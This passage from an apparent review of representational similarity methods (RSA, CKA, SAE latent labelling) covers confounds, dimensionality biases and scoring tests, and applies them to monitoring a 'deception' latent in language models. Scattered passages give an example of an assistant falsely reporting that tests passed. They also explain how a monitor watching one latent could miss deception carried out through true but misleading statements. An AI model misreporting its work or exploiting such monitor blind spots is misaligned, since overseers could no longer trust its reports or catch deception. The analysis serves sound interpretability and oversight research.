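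The second network classified altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing. The first network did not use the pixel. Yet on altered photographs, the RSA score between the two was close to the noise ceiling, about what two normally trained networks would get.

The researchers trained further networks on pixels whose distances were unrelated or opposite to those between the categories. They did this to rule out the possibility that the two networks had learned the same representation and differed only in how their final layers used it. The further networks also relied on the pixel, but their scores were much lower, so the high score came from the arrangement of the pixels.

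In the third study, researchers compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each picture, positioned so that the distances between the categories' patches matched the distances between the categories in the monkeys' recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a normally trained network did.

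This result is less damaging than it may sound. Eight categories have only 28 distances between them, and the researchers placed the patches to reproduce those distances. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, and the network scored low when given those same pictures. An ordinary comparison, which uses the same pictures for both, would therefore have exposed this network, but not one that relied on a confound already present in the original pictures.

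The fourth study examines whether confounds of that kind are likely in ordinary pictures, using the 92 pictures with which Kriegeskorte and colleagues had compared monkeys and people. This time the researchers placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of categories instead of brain data. For example, they put the pixels for animate things near the bottom and those for inanimate things near the top, with the pixels for faces close together. Networks trained on these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained on randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

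Many properties of photographs plausibly follow the same hierarchy. A dog resembles a cat more than an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used only texture might have much the same RDM as one that used only shape. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* suggests that such confounds could explain why networks with high RSA scores fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision. However, Dujmović and colleagues concede that their simulations do not show which confounds, if any, produced the published scores.

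Researchers often test a fitted model on new data, but this does not protect against a confound that runs through the whole collection. The test is weaker still when it reuses the same stimuli. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a dataset in which ten people saw 72 pictures 72 times each. At least 18 papers had trained and tested classifiers on different recordings of the same pictures. This inflated their accuracy by between 4.46% and 7.42%, and the method could even "decode" meaningless, invented categories. A probe for deception would have the same fault if researchers trained it on some paraphrases of a story and tested it on others.

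### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

If researchers can measure a confound, they can try to subtract it. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) do this for the similarity between inputs, a confound that is always present, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Two nearly identical photographs usually produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, including one with random weights.

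Let $K^0$ be the table of similarities between the inputs and $K$ the corresponding table for a network's activations. The correction subtracts the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits $K$:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. After making the same correction for the second network, researchers compare what remains.

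For example, suppose three pairs of inputs have similarities (1, 2, 2), and the same pairs have similarities (7, 9, 10) in one network and (5, 11, 9) in another. The cosine between the two networks' lists is 0.98. For both networks $\hat\alpha$ is 5, so the correction subtracts (5, 10, 10) and leaves (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The cosine between these remainders is −0.32, so the networks seemed alike only because both preserved the similarities among their inputs.

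Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in the first layer of real networks. Linear CKA was 0.99 for two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it adapted to new photographs. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

The correction also helped with text. The researchers adapted a language model to several languages and checked whether it changed less when the data was more similar to English. Across the adapted models, the rank correlation between similarity to the original model and the data's similarity to English was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version.

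The correction assumes that input similarity adds a fixed multiple of itself to the similarities in each layer. This becomes less plausible as layers transform the input further. Cui and colleagues used the corrected CKA to tell pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. It identified every trained pair in the first four of eight blocks of layers, but almost none in the last four. They suggest that the trained networks may also actually differ in the later blocks, because those networks had learned from different classes of images.

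More importantly, the correction removes only the similarity that $K^0$ measures. A single pixel hardly changes the distance between two whole photographs, so subtracting those distances should leave the mimic effect almost intact. With text, researchers could subtract the overlap in vocabulary between passages, which might make two spy stories look less alike. But stories about betrayal can have similar plots without sharing many words.

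The correction also cannot fix a score that is too low. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove this for their codes of direction, which work equally well but have different geometries. Since both codes receive the same inputs and have the same $\hat\alpha$, the correction subtracts the same table from each, and the difference between them remains.

### Vowels with a known arrangement

It is usually hard to tell which choice of stimuli gives the right answer, because nobody knows the true geometry. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A better metric will not save you*, avoid this problem by studying vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, roughly indicate how high and how far back the tongue is. Phoneticians can measure them from a recording with standard signal processing, so the distances between vowels on these two scales provide a reference that is independent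 of the networks under test.

The researchers used recordings in 15 languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories, and compared 27 representations with the reference using RSA. The table gives the median score across the languages.

| Representation | Agreement with the formant geometry |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on speech or other audio | 0.90 |
| Spectral features computed without training | 0.85 |
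| Neural audio codecs, which compress sound | 0.84 |
| First four formants as plain numbers | 0.76 |
| Networks with random weights | 0.50 |
| Network trained on images | 0.33 |

The reference itself consists of formants, but the score is only 0.76 because the reference uses just two of them, on a scale that fits human hearing, and the two sides measure distance differently. A system that contains the right information can therefore still score much lower because of its format.

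A typical claim in this field would be that trained networks recover the geometry of vowels better than simple spectral features do. The difference is only about 0.05, so the researchers asked how much it depends on the choice of vowels. They drew 500 random subsets of each of several sizes from the 28 English categories, and computed the difference between one trained network and one set of spectral features for each subset.

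| Number of vowel categories | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

Two analysts who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the average gap of 0.0545. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of analysts would find the spectral features ahead. By contrast, increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 changes the average gap by only 0.005.

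The number of categories hardly affects the average, but it strongly affects how far a single choice of categories can mislead. With 12 or more categories, the spread is smaller than the gap. This is partly because five categories provide only ten distances, while large subsets of the same 28 vowels mostly overlap. The figure of 0.146 also comes from one pair of representations in one language. Still, Spanish has only five categories in this dataset, and a test of a few hand-picked concepts would have a similar limitation.

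The ranking of the models is more stable than the gaps between them. When the 16 trained and spectral representations were ranked on two random sets of 14 English vowels, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.64 between the rankings from RSA and Procrustes. With two random sets of five vowels, the correlation was only 0.31. So the choice of stimuli affects the ranking more than the choice of measure does when the sets are small, but the measure can have the larger effect when they are bigger.

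Dividing the stimuli into coarser categories can also make weak representations look better. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, scores rose by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations and 0.03 for the six strongest. Discarding short recordings also affected the results. In Polish, the spectral features outscored the trained network by 0.047 when the researchers kept every vowel, but by only 0.002 when they dropped vowels shorter than a tenth of a second.

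Four summary statistics of how widely a set of vowels was spread explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap, so the researchers recommend that papers list every category they compare. For deception, a paper would say whether its test included white lies, poker bluffs, misleading but true statements and surprise parties. Deception has no measurement like vowel formants that researchers could use to check which of those lists gives the right answer.

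### Stimuli that separate the candidates

If researchers know which two properties they might confuse, they can choose stimuli in which the two vary independently. Suppose the stimuli are ten honest test reports and ten spy novels. If we record deception and fiction as 0 or 1 for each text, the distance between any two texts is the same for both properties, across all 190 pairs. Adding ten false test reports and ten novels about gardeners lowers the correlation between the two sets of distances from 1 to −0.03.

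Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, separated objects from their backgrounds. They used monkey recordings from Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that ranks networks by how well a linear encoding model can predict brain responses from the networks' activations. The monkeys had seen pictures of objects on random backgrounds. For 168 pairs of pictures, the researchers gave the network either the picture the monkey had seen or one with the same object, in the same pose, on a different background.

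Changing the background cut the explained variance by more than half for the four networks tested. Much of the score therefore came from something other than the objects, although the benchmark is meant to measure object recognition. The networks may still have been accurate models of the monkeys' neurons, which may respond to backgrounds too, but the benchmark's name was a poor description of what the score measured. The remaining explained variance could also depend on other confounds, such as the texture of the objects.

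A different approach starts from rival models and looks for stimuli on which they disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that one model would classify as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7, an image's score is

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}.$$

The score is a minimum, so it is high only if model A is confident that the image shows a 7 and not a 3, while model B is confident of the reverse. A program starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the score. People then judge the result, and because they cannot agree with both models, every high-scoring image counts against at least one of them.

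Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. All nine models had learned from the same standard collection of digits, which many kinds of model classify almost perfectly, but the controversial images revealed large differences between them. Many of the images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both classifiers. No model fully explained the human judgements. The one that matched them best had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart.

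Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended the idea to distances. They took six networks with the same architecture but different training, and searched for sets of synthetic faces on which the networks predicted different dissimilarities. The search took each network in turn as the true model, generated data from it, and computed how much better that network would predict the data than the best of the other five. Ninety people, thirty for each of three sets, then arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked.

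With randomly chosen faces, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others. The same was true with faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences, although people's judgements were very consistent and every network came close to the noise ceiling. With the controversial faces, one network clearly predicted the judgements best, and it did so again with a second set. This network had learned to recover the settings a program used to draw faces, and the researchers note that it had an advantage because the same program drew the test faces.

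The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a score near the noise ceiling. All six networks predicted the judgements about as well as the data allowed, so without a harder test, researchers could have judged five of them too favourably. But controversial stimuli can separate only the models that researchers include. If all of those models rely on the same confound, they will agree, and the search will find no stimuli that separate them.

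Model metamers can reveal a mismatch without a rival model. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same. Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated model metamers, which are images or sounds that produce nearly the same activations in some layer as a natural one. When they matched a late layer, people often could not recognise the metamers. Such a layer responds in nearly the same way to stimuli that look or sound very different to people, and a comparison based only on natural stimuli might never reveal this. For a latent thought to represent deception, the equivalent would be a passage that activates it exactly as a real lie does but that no reader would call deceptive.

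### Whether RSA is at fault

Defenders of RSA can point out that it worked as intended in these experiments. It compares geometries, and the geometries were similar on the stimuli used. When Dujmović and colleagues removed the telltale pixel, RSA gave low scores. On this view, the mistake was choosing stimuli that could not separate the hypotheses and then inferring more than the score supports. Other methods are no safer, since the Brain-Score example used a linear encoding model, and Golan and colleagues expect the flexibility of such models to make rivals even harder to tell apart.

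Dujmović and colleagues largely agree, and say that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They see no problem when researchers build an RDM from an explicit hypothesis, for instance that brightness alone explains the responses, and test it against data. The problem arises when both RDMs come from complex systems that process natural images, because a match then has too many possible explanations.

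A defender might go further and argue, as some structuralists do, that the geometry is the representation. On this view, the single-pixel network represents the altered photographs much as the normal network does. But the two networks still represent the original photographs quite differently, so even a structuralist could not generalise from one set of pictures to another. An overseer needs to generalise this way, because a deployed model will receive inputs that were not in the test.

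The defence of RSA as a measure therefore seems right, but choosing stimuli is hard because researchers can vary only the properties they have thought of. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can remove every unknown confound from natural images. A high score is evidence of a shared concept only to the extent that the most plausible alternatives would have produced a low score on the same stimuli.

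### The nearest confound of a deception latent

Even an ordinary confound can mislead a test of a single latent. For the latent labelled "deception", the closest confound is betrayal, and four kinds of text can distinguish the two.

| | Somebody is betrayed | Nobody is betrayed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody lies | A con man robs a widow who trusts him | An assistant reports that code passed tests it never ran |
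| Nobody lies | A general openly changes sides | An assistant accurately reports that the tests failed |

Fiction about liars mostly belongs in the top left cell, and the ordinary text that researchers use for contrast mostly belongs in the bottom right. A latent for deception and a latent for betrayal would both be active on the fiction and inactive on the ordinary text, so adding more examples of either kind would not distinguish the two latents. The general and the false test report would distinguish them, because only one of the latents should be active on each example.

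An overseer who has checked a "deception" latent only on fiction about liars has not tested it against its nearest confound. Adding a few false reports to the test is not enough if the results are combined into a single score. In a set of 98 lies from novels and 2 false test reports, a latent that detects every lie from the novels but misses both reports still detects 98% of the lies.

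## Dimensionality, variance and flexible fitting

Even with well-chosen stimuli, a comparison can mislead because of how researchers measure or fit the representations. Researchers use the word "dimensionality" for several of these problems. A network may have more units than the experiment has stimuli. A fitted map may have enough free parameters to make different networks look alike. A few features may account for most of the variance in the activations, even though the network relies just as much on other features. Some concepts also need several dimensions, so no single latent can represent them.

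### Unrelated systems with a score of 0.99

Suppose two systems respond to $n$ stimuli with pure noise. The first has $p$ units and the second has $q$, and every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two systems' responses are unrelated, so a good measure should give them a score near 0.

The numerator of linear CKA, $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2$, has one term for each of the $pq$ pairs of units. Each term is the square of a sum of $n$ products of independent numbers, and its expected value is $n$. The numerator is therefore about $npq$. In the denominator, $X^{\top}X$ has $p$ diagonal entries of about $n$ each, and about $p^2$ other entries whose expected square is $n$, so $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2 \approx pn^2 + p^2n = np(n+p)$. The same holds for $Y$ with $q$ in place of $p$, which gives

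$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{npq}{\sqrt{np(n+p)\; nq(n+q)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{q}\right)}} .$$

| Stimuli | Units in each system | CKA expected from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

When there are many more units than stimuli, random activity patterns are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular. The table of inner products for each system then has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This shared pattern raises their CKA score, but it reflects only that each stimulus is identical to itself.

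The debiased version of CKA leaves the diagonal out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables of inner products with zeros on their diagonals, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The numerator becomes

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right],$$

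and the score is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The first term in the brackets multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the other two take over the job of centring. For unrelated systems, the score is close to 0 and can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested both versions by comparing brain recordings from the THINGS project with the layers of two image classifiers. The recordings were fMRI and MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. As controls, they replaced the brain responses with random numbers, or shuffled them so that the response to one picture was paired with the network's activation for another. Shuffling breaks only the correspondence between the two systems, so a high score on shuffled data cannot come from a shared response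 to the pictures.

Ordinary CKA gave the random numbers high scores. It scored shuffled fMRI data almost as high as correctly paired fMRI data, and it scored shuffled and correctly paired MEG data equally. Debiased CKA was about zero in both controls. For correctly paired data, it was slightly positive with fMRI and zero with MEG. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established finding that early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later ones.

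The bias also distorts comparisons between brain areas. In this study, the primary visual cortex (V1) had 997 voxels on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 pictures and a much wider network layer, the formula gives 0.76 for noise with as many voxels as V1 and 0.37 for noise with as many as the face area. V1 could therefore seem to match the network better only because it has more voxels.

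### Identical populations with a score of 0.40

Debiased CKA can also be too low. An electrode array records a small sample of the neurons in an area, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate the effect of this sampling. They measure the dimensionality of a representation by its participation ratio,

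$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over 300 directions, $\gamma$ is 300, and if one direction has nearly all of it, $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ recorded neurons, debiased CKA comes out at about the true value multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}} .$$

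For two identical populations with $\gamma = 300$ and 200 recorded neurons each, the factor is 0.40, although the true score is 1. The factor also explains why the debiased score looked safe in tests with noise, where the true value is 0 and multiplying it by any factor leaves it unchanged.

Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one area of one monkey's brain into two groups, whose true similarity should be 1 on average. The older estimators fell well short of 1, while the new one came close even with few electrodes. Between two monkeys, it gave a similarity of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for IT. A network that scores 0.3 against a monkey's IT may therefore match it about as well as another monkey does.

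This correction matters mostly for brains, because researchers can measure every unit of an artificial network. The number of stimuli matters for both brains and networks, and tests of language models commonly use sets of a hundred texts even though each layer has thousands of units.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These biases affect the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim that Huh and colleagues made in 2024. They proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures. If every capable learner ended up with the same representation, people might have it too, and there would be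 more reason to trust human labels for a network's features.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the analysis with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises CKA by chance. They also tend to be deeper, which gives them more chances of a high score because the original analysis reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 24-layer models have 576.

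To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, using the same order for every layer, and recomputed the highest score each time. If $\tau$ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. For each picture, this measure counts how many of the ten most similar pictures in the vision model match the ten most similar captions in the language model. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations converge on which things are neighbours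 but not on the distances between them.

The shared neighbours may be rather distant. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest picture to a car may be any other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, but it stayed stable when they used the nearest 1% of each collection instead. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their overlap in larger collections even with a fixed number of neighbours.

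So vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For example, the vision model may put a car next to others photographed from the same angle, while the language model puts the car's caption next to captions for cars of the same make. Koepke and colleagues found that neither stronger language models nor richer captions removed this difference. Monkeys and people showed a similar pattern, with distances that matched overall but not among human faces.

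The loss of the global trend is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that it can result from calibrating a maximum over layers. Suppose one layer scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The first layer's calibrated score is 0.44. Calibrating the higher score, 0.50, against the higher chance level, 0.40, gives only 0.17, although the first layer matches as well as before. More capable models can have layers with higher chance levels, so this method can lower their scores more.

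In one family of language models, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they calibrated a fixed layer instead, either in the middle or at the end, the correlation stayed positive. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also note that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found.

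All these studies compare networks with one another. Networks could converge on a representation that people don't share, so even a settled answer would leave the match with human concepts untested.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often transform a network's activations, for example with a linear map, before comparing them with human data, because a network may contain the right information but give it the wrong weight. However, this fitting can also remove real differences between networks. Suppose two networks both represent whether an object is alive and what colour it is. The first scales these dimensions by 3 and 1, and the second by 1 and 3, so the first groups objects mostly by whether they are alive and the second mostly by colour. If researchers can reweight each dimension, they can turn either network's geometry into the other's, and both will predict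 the human data equally well.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this kind of fitting picks the wrong model. They gave 20 vision models the odd-one-out task from THINGS. If $X$ has one row of activations per picture, the similarities after fitting are

$$S = XWW^{\top}X^{\top},$$

where training chooses the matrix $W$ so that the similarities predict people's choices. A model with 1,000 units in its final layer has a million adjustable numbers in $W$. Fitted to the human data, several models came close to the noise ceiling, and none stood out as the best.

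With real people, nobody knows which model is right, so Avitan and Golan ran simulations in which they did know. They used each of the 20 fitted models in turn as the simulated participant, sampling answers from its predicted probabilities with as much variability as real participants show. They then fitted a new $W$ to these answers for each of the 20 models, including the one that had produced them, and tested how well each model predicted further answers about pictures not used in the fitting. The method succeeded if the model that had produced the answers predicted the further ones best. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

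With a few thousand answers, the method identified the true source less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical number for a small-scale experiment, it was right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million answers, its accuracy stayed below 80%. The models predicted answers about new pictures, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the failures.

The number of adjustable parameters does not seem to explain the errors either, because reducing every model to 500 dimensions did not help. The errors were also systematic, with one version of CLIP often ranking first on answers that other models had produced. Models were harder to identify if fitting had changed their geometry a lot or if their fitted representations had many effective dimensions. In a larger set of 30 models, the method correctly identified whether the source model had been trained with labels, without labels, or on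 pictures with text only 73.7% of the time.

Using a less flexible map made the source easier to identify, but it also made the models worse at predicting people. Avitan and Golan suggest looking for stimuli on which the fitted models disagree, much as Golan and colleagues did with faces. Their figures apply to one task and one set of models, and the problem may be more or less severe with brain recordings. The simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates, which is never the case when the source is a human mind.

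A good fit is therefore evidence that a linear map can recover people's judgements from information in the network, but only weak evidence that the network itself organises things as people do. The same applies to SAEs. If researchers predict people's ratings of deception by fitting weights to thousands of latents, they learn something about the dictionary as a whole, but the prediction could be excellent even if the latent labelled "deception" had a weight of zero.

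### Two features the network computes equally well

Many measures also use variance as a guide to importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built networks in which a feature's variance did not match its importance. Each network received 32 binary inputs and was trained on two unrelated tasks. The easy task was to detect whether a particular input was 1, and the hard task was to detect whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. After training, the network performed both tasks perfectly on new inputs, using the same kind of linear readout from its second-to-last layer.

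Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%, as Lampinen and colleagues report in their later discussion of the experiment. This was partly because the network had learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity, so the variance may be divided among more dimensions. Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

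The hard feature was important despite its small variance. The researchers could reverse the network's answer to the hard question for every input, without changing the easy answers, by shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answers did.

A short calculation shows what such an imbalance does to RSA. Suppose a layer contains only the two features, each present in half the stimuli, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Up to a constant, the squared distance between stimuli $i$ and $j$ is

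$$D_{ij} = 10\,E_{ij} + H_{ij},$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if the stimuli differ in the easy feature and 0 otherwise, and $H_{ij}$ does the same for the hard feature. Across many pairs, $E$ and $H$ are nearly uncorrelated and vary equally. A network that computes only the easy feature has an RDM proportional to $E$, and its correlation with $D$ is $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$. For a network that computes only the hard feature, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$. Linear CKA gives the same two numbers. The first network cannot answer half of the questions, yet it looks almost identical to the one that answers them all.

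Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks. In some cases, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. This also casts doubt on some noise ceilings. If two people compute a hard feature in different ways, their brain responses may not match on that feature. A ceiling based on the match between people would then leave the feature out, and a model could reach the ceiling without representing it.

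The preference for simple features is common but not universal. In one experiment with pictures of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for most of the variance in plain convolutional networks, while shape accounted for most of it in networks with connections that skip layers. Some combinations of training methods slightly favoured hard features.

### What a reconstruction loss can miss

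Lampinen and colleagues infer that SAEs may share this bias, because SAEs are trained to reduce squared reconstruction error. If an SAE ignores a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance, its explained variance falls by at most 5 percentage points, however much the network depends on that feature. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, as much as seven such features could account for.

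The sparsity penalty makes this worse for weak features. Suppose a feature moves the activation by a distance $a$ along a direction that no other latent covers, and a latent with a direction of length 1 responds with strength $f$. Its contribution to the loss is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f ,$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the best strength is zero and the latent never becomes active. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the network does with the feature.

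Deception may be hard in this sense. To recognise a false test report, a network has to compare the reported result with the actual one. The report is false when the two differ, so neither reveals the answer alone, as with the hard question in the experiment. The vocabulary of spy novels is much easier to detect. If language models have a similar bias, an SAE is more likely to recover the vocabulary than the comparison, and a labelling model might well call the resulting latent "deception".

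Researchers can't solve this by giving every direction equal weight. In the small network, the output depends on only two dimensions of the layer, so equal weighting would mostly amplify activity that has no effect on the answers. Experiments that change a feature can confirm that it matters, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose which features to change, so weak features that those tools miss don't get tested.

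### Concepts that need more than one latent

An SAE may also recover all the information about a concept without having a latent for it. Networks often represent concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle along a curved, low-dimensional shape called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports such shapes for days, years, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1-8B. The shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from Wednesday's typical position to Thursday's, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

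Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. A latent whose direction points at Wednesday receives an input of 1 on Wednesday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Thursday, so its activation can't be used to distinguish those two days. If its threshold is 0.7, it is active only on Wednesday, and "Wednesday" is an accurate label. Seven latents of this kind can cover the circle, but no single latent represents the day of the week, and none of the seven labels includes the fact that Sunday is next to Monday.

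Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the whole manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that are active together, shatter it into regions that each have a separate latent, or dilute it among many latents that partly overlap. They tested five types of SAE on Llama and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that were active on every tenth year, apparently tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

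This could explain why SAEs with different random starts find different latents. Two dictionaries may divide the same curve at different points, as in the earlier example of latents for times of day, and be equally accurate. This could also explain why changing a single latent often has little or erratic effect. Such a change can push the activation off the curve, to a point ordinary text never produces, instead of moving it along the curve.

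To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each latent was on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fitted the model

$$\log P(s) = c + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the terms $h_i$ reflect how often each latent is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Latents for Wednesday and Thursday may never be active on the same token, so a strong negative coupling can be a sign that they belong to one concept. The couplings revealed groups for days, colours and temperatures that did not show up when the latents' directions were compared. They also revealed a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. However,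 Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to several things at once.

Deception might have a similar structure. Suppose a model represents how misleading a statement is along a curve that runs from candour through evasion and half-truths to outright lies. An SAE could divide the curve among several latents, and the one labelled "deception" might cover only the lies. Nearly every passage that activates it would fit the label. But if the model misled a user with carefully chosen true statements, a neighbouring latent, perhaps labelled "diplomatic phrasing", would activate instead, and an alarm that monitors only the "deception" latent would not go off.

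## Whether a label predicts when the feature is active

A label is also a prediction about when a latent is active, and researchers can test it without comparing any geometry. A latent labelled "deception" should be active on deceptive text and inactive on other text. Language models can run this check on millions of labels, so it has become the standard test. How much researchers learn from it depends mainly on which texts they include.

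### Three automated tests

After one language model writes a label, a second model, the scorer, uses it to predict the feature's activity on some passages. Paulo and colleagues compare several versions of this test, three of which are in common use.

| Test | What the scorer sees besides the label | What the scorer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How strongly the feature is active on each token |
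| Detection | A passage | Whether the feature is active anywhere in it |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. For detection and fuzzing, researchers use accuracy or the AUC, which is the probability that the scorer rates a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

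Detection and fuzzing can expose different faults in a label. Suppose a latent is active on "the" in legal contracts and has the label "the word 'the'". The label does well in fuzzing because the marked tokens are all "the", but it fails in detection because nearly every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against passages. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

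*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature gets a similar score each time by changing one step of the procedure per experiment, using about 250 latents in each. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. Scores are repeatable if this value is near 1 and not if it is near or below 0. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

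| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
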